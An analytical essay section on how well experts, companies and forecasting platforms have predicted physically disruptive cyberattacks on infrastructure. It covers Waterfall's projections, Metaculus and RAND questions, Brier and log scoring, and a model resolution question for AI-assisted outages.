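Thirty years without such an attack are hard to reconcile with versions of the warning that imply a high, constant risk. If the chance had been 10% every year since 1996, the probability of getting through 30 years without an attack would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 2% a year, it would be 55%. The record therefore fits a low, constant risk well, but it can't exclude a risk that has recently risen.

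Sceptics have also made predictions that are hard to test. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means to an end, that no cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that one was highly unlikely to do so in future. He has a good case so far by that definition, since no confirmed cyber sabotage of infrastructure is publicly known to have killed anyone. But he set no deadline, and he did not count sabotage as war. Anyone who took his title to mean that hackers would not cause blackouts was proved wrong in December 2015, when a cyberattack cut power in parts of Ukraine.

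### What did experts expect in Ukraine?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, many people expected a cyberattack that would black out Ukraine at once. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) calls this the expected "kill strike" and says that many Western assumptions collapsed when it didn't happen. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* also describes "grand predictions" of cyber war from pundits and academics.

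But Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that same February that most expert commentary was downplaying the danger. The two accounts may describe different experts, or people may remember the alarming forecasts better because those failed. Nobody can settle this by counting forecasts, because few of the experts gave a probability. Carnegie urged its readers to think in probabilities and not be "seduced by the false certainty of predictions".

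Whether a forecast was right also depends on its threshold. Sandworm caused a power outage in Ukraine in October 2022, so a forecast that hackers would cause at least one there that year was right, while a forecast that they would black out the whole country in the first week of the invasion was wrong. Someone who doubted both forecasts was right only about the nationwide blackout, and could easily have forgotten doubting the other.

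Later assessments also disagree. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) found that verdicts on the first year and a half of the war "run the gamut", with some writers calling the war's cyber operations a game changer. Bateman concluded that missiles and shells did orders of magnitude more damage than cyberattacks to nearly every kind of target that both hit. These judgements are mostly about military value, so a forecaster can accept Bateman's and still expect more blackouts.

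The reason a forecast missed should inform the next one. The Atlantic Council credits Ukrainian and NATO defences but also blames Russia's poor coordination of hacking with its military operations. If defence was the main reason, the same attack might succeed against a less prepared country.

### Waterfall's 15,000 sites

Waterfall Security (2023) made the unusually specific prediction that, at the then-current rate of growth, cyberattacks in 2027 would cause shutdowns or other physical consequences at more than 15,000 industrial sites worldwide.

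The forecast became harder to test as others repeated it. Industrial Cyber's *Waterfall 2023 Threat Report detects OT cyberattacks with physical consequences increasing exponentially* (2023) puts it at "up to 15,000" sites "within the next five years". Any smaller number would satisfy "up to 15,000", and "within the next five years" could mean a running total rather than the count for one year.

Waterfall started from about 150 affected sites in 2022. Attacks had more than doubled each year since 2020, and Reed reports that the company estimated both attacks and sites were growing tenfold every two and a half years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, both would increase a hundredfold in five years. The table compares the implied path with Waterfall's later counts.

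| Year | Attacks, projected | Attacks, counted | Sites, projected | Sites, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Starting point | 57 | Starting point | More than 150 |
| 2023 | 140 | 68 | 380 | 412 |
| 2024 | 360 | 76 | 950 | 1,015 |
| 2025 | 900 | 57 | 2,400 | Not published |
| 2026 | 2,300 | Not yet published | 6,000 | Not yet published |
| 2027 | 5,700 | – | 15,000 | – |

Through 2024, the number of affected sites closely matched the projection, but the number of attacks was only about a fifth of what was projected. The match for sites was largely luck, because three incidents accounted for nearly all of that year's sites. The counts are also unstable. Waterfall Security first reported more than 500 sites for 2023, but its later report, *The 2025 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2025), gives 412. From a base of 500, the widely reported 146% rise in 2024 would have been about 103% at most.

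The prediction hasn't formally failed, because 2027 has not begun. If there were again 57 attacks that year, each would have to hit an average of 263 sites, compared with 13 in 2024. One attack through a widely used supplier could conceivably reach thousands of sites, but the prediction would then come true without the growth it was based on. It may also be difficult to score, since Waterfall's latest report has no total for sites, an omission that Peterson notes with approval.

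A shorter-term forecast has already failed. In April 2024 Waterfall predicted 100 attacks for that year, but the count was 76. If attacks were independent and 100 had been the right average, a total of 76 or fewer would occur less than one time in 100. Dark Reading's *2023* (2024), a commentary on the same Waterfall report, gives expected growth of 90% to 100%, which would have meant about 130 to 136 attacks.

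Waterfall attributed the slow growth of 2023 to ransomware gangs' shift to stealing files, and expected that shift to level off. Ginter and colleagues gave the same shift as one reason for the fall in 2025, and Waterfall Security's *Webinar* (2026) attributes most of that fall to temporary factors. Since the shift was cited again two years later, it may not be temporary.

As part of the 2023 forecast, Waterfall also warned that tools such as ChatGPT could "materially accelerate the growth" of these attacks, according to Industrial Cyber. Two years later, the annual total had returned to its starting level.

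Forecasts have also been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, was 20 percentage points too low, probably in part because respondents didn't extend the existing trend. Extending a trend would have helped with test scores, though it misled Waterfall about attacks. A developer can raise a score by building a better model, but an attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out, and that willingness can change abruptly. Iran's record before 2026 suggested about a 4% chance of the disruption that its hackers then caused.

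### The record of forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms publish questions with deadlines and combine the answers of many participants. Metaculus has run several on infrastructure. *Will critical US infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks before 2023* had 440 participants. Fewer people answered *Will China make a successful, major cyberattack on Taiwanese critical infrastructure* (2022) and *Will an attack on the electrical grid cause an extended power outage*, which was not limited to cyberattacks.

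| Event | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Russian cyberattack on critical US infrastructure before 2023 | 1% | No |
| Major Chinese cyberattack on Taiwanese infrastructure in 2022 | 1% | No |
| Attack on the grid causes an extended outage in a major US city | 5% | No |
| AI cyberattack causes a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 1% | No |
| US accuses Iran of an act of cyberwar in the second half of 2025 | 11% | No |
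| AI-enabled state attack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 | 4% | No |
| Russian cyberattack has a physical effect on energy or transport in a NATO country before 2026 | 4% | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Chinese cyberattack on Taiwan's electricity before 2030 | 55% in October 2024 | Open |
| Cyberattack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout before 2028 | 11% | Open |

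The first six questions resolved as "No", and the crowds had given each a low probability of "Yes". If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there was a 79% chance of six "No" outcomes. If every true probability was three times as high, the chance was still 46%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.7, so the record is barely evidence that the crowds were well calibrated rather than underestimating the risk threefold.

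Final forecasts also make a crowd look more accurate, because little time remains when they are made. On the question about AI-enabled state attacks, the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded a consensus of about 20% in mid-January 2026 and 15% in mid-February, before the final 4%. A fair test would use the forecast from a date fixed in advance. Metaculus sets a "spot scoring time" for this purpose. For the billion-dollar question by dschwarz and will_aldred, that time was two days after the question opened.

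The undecided question shows how much the wording matters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024) closed on 1 January 2026, three days after Russian attackers had left control devices at Polish energy sites unable to start. Ginter and colleagues class the attack as a near miss because the power stayed on, but RAND's rules count "damage to equipment", so the question could well resolve as "Yes". The crowd's 4% forecast would then look poor.

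Participants had already realised from another case that an eligible attack could come to light long after it happened. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a woman over attacks by a group that they said Russia's military intelligence had founded and directed. One attack, in November 2024, had spoiled meat and caused an ammonia leak at a Los Angeles processing plant. Participants noted in their discussion on the RAND Forecasting Initiative that it fell within the question's dates but had escaped their attention for a year. It didn't count, because a meat plant is neither energy nor transport.

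Some forecasting questions exclude events that later turn out to matter. Good Judgment Open excluded interference with water systems unless it caused deaths and substantial injury, so the known effects of the 2026 water campaign would not have qualified. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on AI would not have counted Colonial Pipeline, because it excluded precautionary shutdowns. In Metaculus' *If there is a successful Russian cyberattack on US infrastructure in 2022* (2022), 276 people forecast which systems Russia would hit, but the answers resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because no attack had met the condition.

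The open questions need similar care. Only 34 people had contributed to the 55% forecast on Metaculus' *Will China carry out a cyberattack on Taiwan’s electricity infrastructure before 2030*. The American blackout question concerns attacks *on* AI systems, so an AI-executed attack on an ordinary substation might not count.

The longest-range forecast with a clear threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median expert gave a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by the end of 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies probabilities of roughly 31% and 35% by then. Unlike Hayden's warning, this forecast can turn out to be too high. Respondents most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into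 critical infrastructure as the causes.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Under the two common rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better in the forms below.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

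Brier = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score, or log loss, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Suppose the true chance of an attack is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. One who says 2% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964. The mistake raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0064, or about 7%. It raises the expected log loss, measured in nats because we use natural logarithms, from 0.325 to 0.409, an increase of 0.084, or 26%.

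The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If the true probability is 10%, forecasts of 18% and 2% both raise the expected score by 0.0064. Expected log loss rises by 0.025 nats for the 18% forecast, less than a third of the increase for 2%. That asymmetry is useful for rare and serious attacks, since planning around 2% when the truth is 10% underestimates the risk fivefold. But under log loss, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite loss, which no later success can offset. It makes sense to publish both scores and to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

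A low average score means little without a comparison. The final forecasts on the six questions that resolved "No" have an average Brier score of about 0.003, but someone who answered 0% to all six would have scored a perfect zero. A better test is whether a forecaster beats someone who simply repeats the base rate. Good Judgment Open ranks participants against one another, but on a question that resolves "No", the top-ranked participants are those who gave the lowest probabilities earliest.

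Platform rules can also distort a forecaster's record. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participants could quit a question and receive no scores for the days after they quit. Anyone assessing a forecaster should check what happened on the questions the forecaster quit.

### Why doesn't one attack settle the matter?

Suppose we consider two forecasters equally credible, and one gives an attack a 10% chance while the other gives it 2%. If the attack doesn't happen, the second forecaster gets the better score, and this will occur nine times in ten even if 10% was correct. Our confidence in the second forecaster should therefore rise only from 50% to 52%. If the attack does happen, our confidence in the first should rise to 83%, although that forecaster may give the same 10% for every event.

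It takes many questions to tell whether a 10% forecast or a 2% forecast is right. If 10% is right, each independent question adds an average of 0.084 nats of evidence, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes about 36 questions. If 2% is right, it takes nearly 60. At one question a year, either would take decades.

The practical way to score new forecasts is to use sets of related questions. Metaculus' *Which of these US infrastructure sectors will be hit* split ransomware attacks by target into water treatment, pipelines, aviation, meatpacking and nuclear energy. A fuller set could combine five sectors, three severity classes and four half-year periods, which makes 60 questions over two years. Mild events would happen often enough to test calibration early. Including questions about severe events would also reveal inconsistent forecasts, because an event of class 3 can't be more likely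 than one of class 2 or above.

Sixty questions still provide fewer than 60 independent tests, because a single war could turn a dozen answers to "Yes" in the same month, and every class 3 event also counts at the level below. Forecasters should report scores by period and by campaign as well as overall, so that readers can see whether a good or bad score comes mostly from one campaign, which is closer to one observation than to twelve.

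### A model question

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI-assisted or AI-executed cyberattack cause at least 10,000 people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or the European Union to lose electricity, running water or district heating for at least one hour?*

1. Threshold: add together everyone who loses service in one campaign, even if they use different utilities. If only the number of customer accounts is public, count each as two people. A utility's precautionary shutdown counts. A boil-water notice alone does not.
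2. Date: the loss must begin in 2027, whenever the public learns of it.
3. Source: a government agency, a regulator or the utility must publicly confirm that a cyberattack caused the loss. If they disagree, follow the body that examined the technical evidence. Attackers' claims and anonymous officials are not enough.
4. Late disclosure: give a provisional answer on 30 June 2028 and a final one on 31 December 2029. If a qualifying case emerges in between, change the answer and recalculate every score. Record later revelations without rescoring.
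5. AI involvement: the confirming body, an AI company or a security firm that investigated must name a step that an AI model performed, such as writing a tool or choosing a target, and describe the evidence. Translating a message does not count. If no such evidence is public by the final date, the answer is "No".

The fourth rule allows two years because the attack on the Los Angeles meat plant took 13 months to become widely known. The fifth rule is stricter than RAND's, which accepted any credible report that called an attack "AI-powered" or something similar. It is also more precise than Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, where the judge had to decide what was important. The fifth rule doesn't require proof that the attack depended on AI, because investigators can seldom provide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident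 reports rarely allow anyone to attribute even a trend to AI with confidence.

Under a strict rule, the question measures only documented use of AI, so forecasters have to allow for missing or late evidence. If the chance of such an attack is 5%, the chance that the attackers used AI is 80%, and the chance that proof becomes public in time is 40% (all invented figures), the correct forecast is 1.6%. An identical question without the fifth rule should run alongside this one. If the version without the rule resolves "Yes" and the AI version resolves "No", readers will know that an attack happened and that only the evidence about AI was missing.

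The question writer should test the rules on past cases before forecasting begins, ignoring the fifth rule and the limits on date and country. The 2024 attack on heating in Lviv clearly resolves as "Yes". The British generator and Polish energy site cases resolve as "No" because no customers are known to have lost service. Sandworm's October 2022 outage also resolves as "No" because nobody has published the number of people affected, though it may be far more than 10,000.
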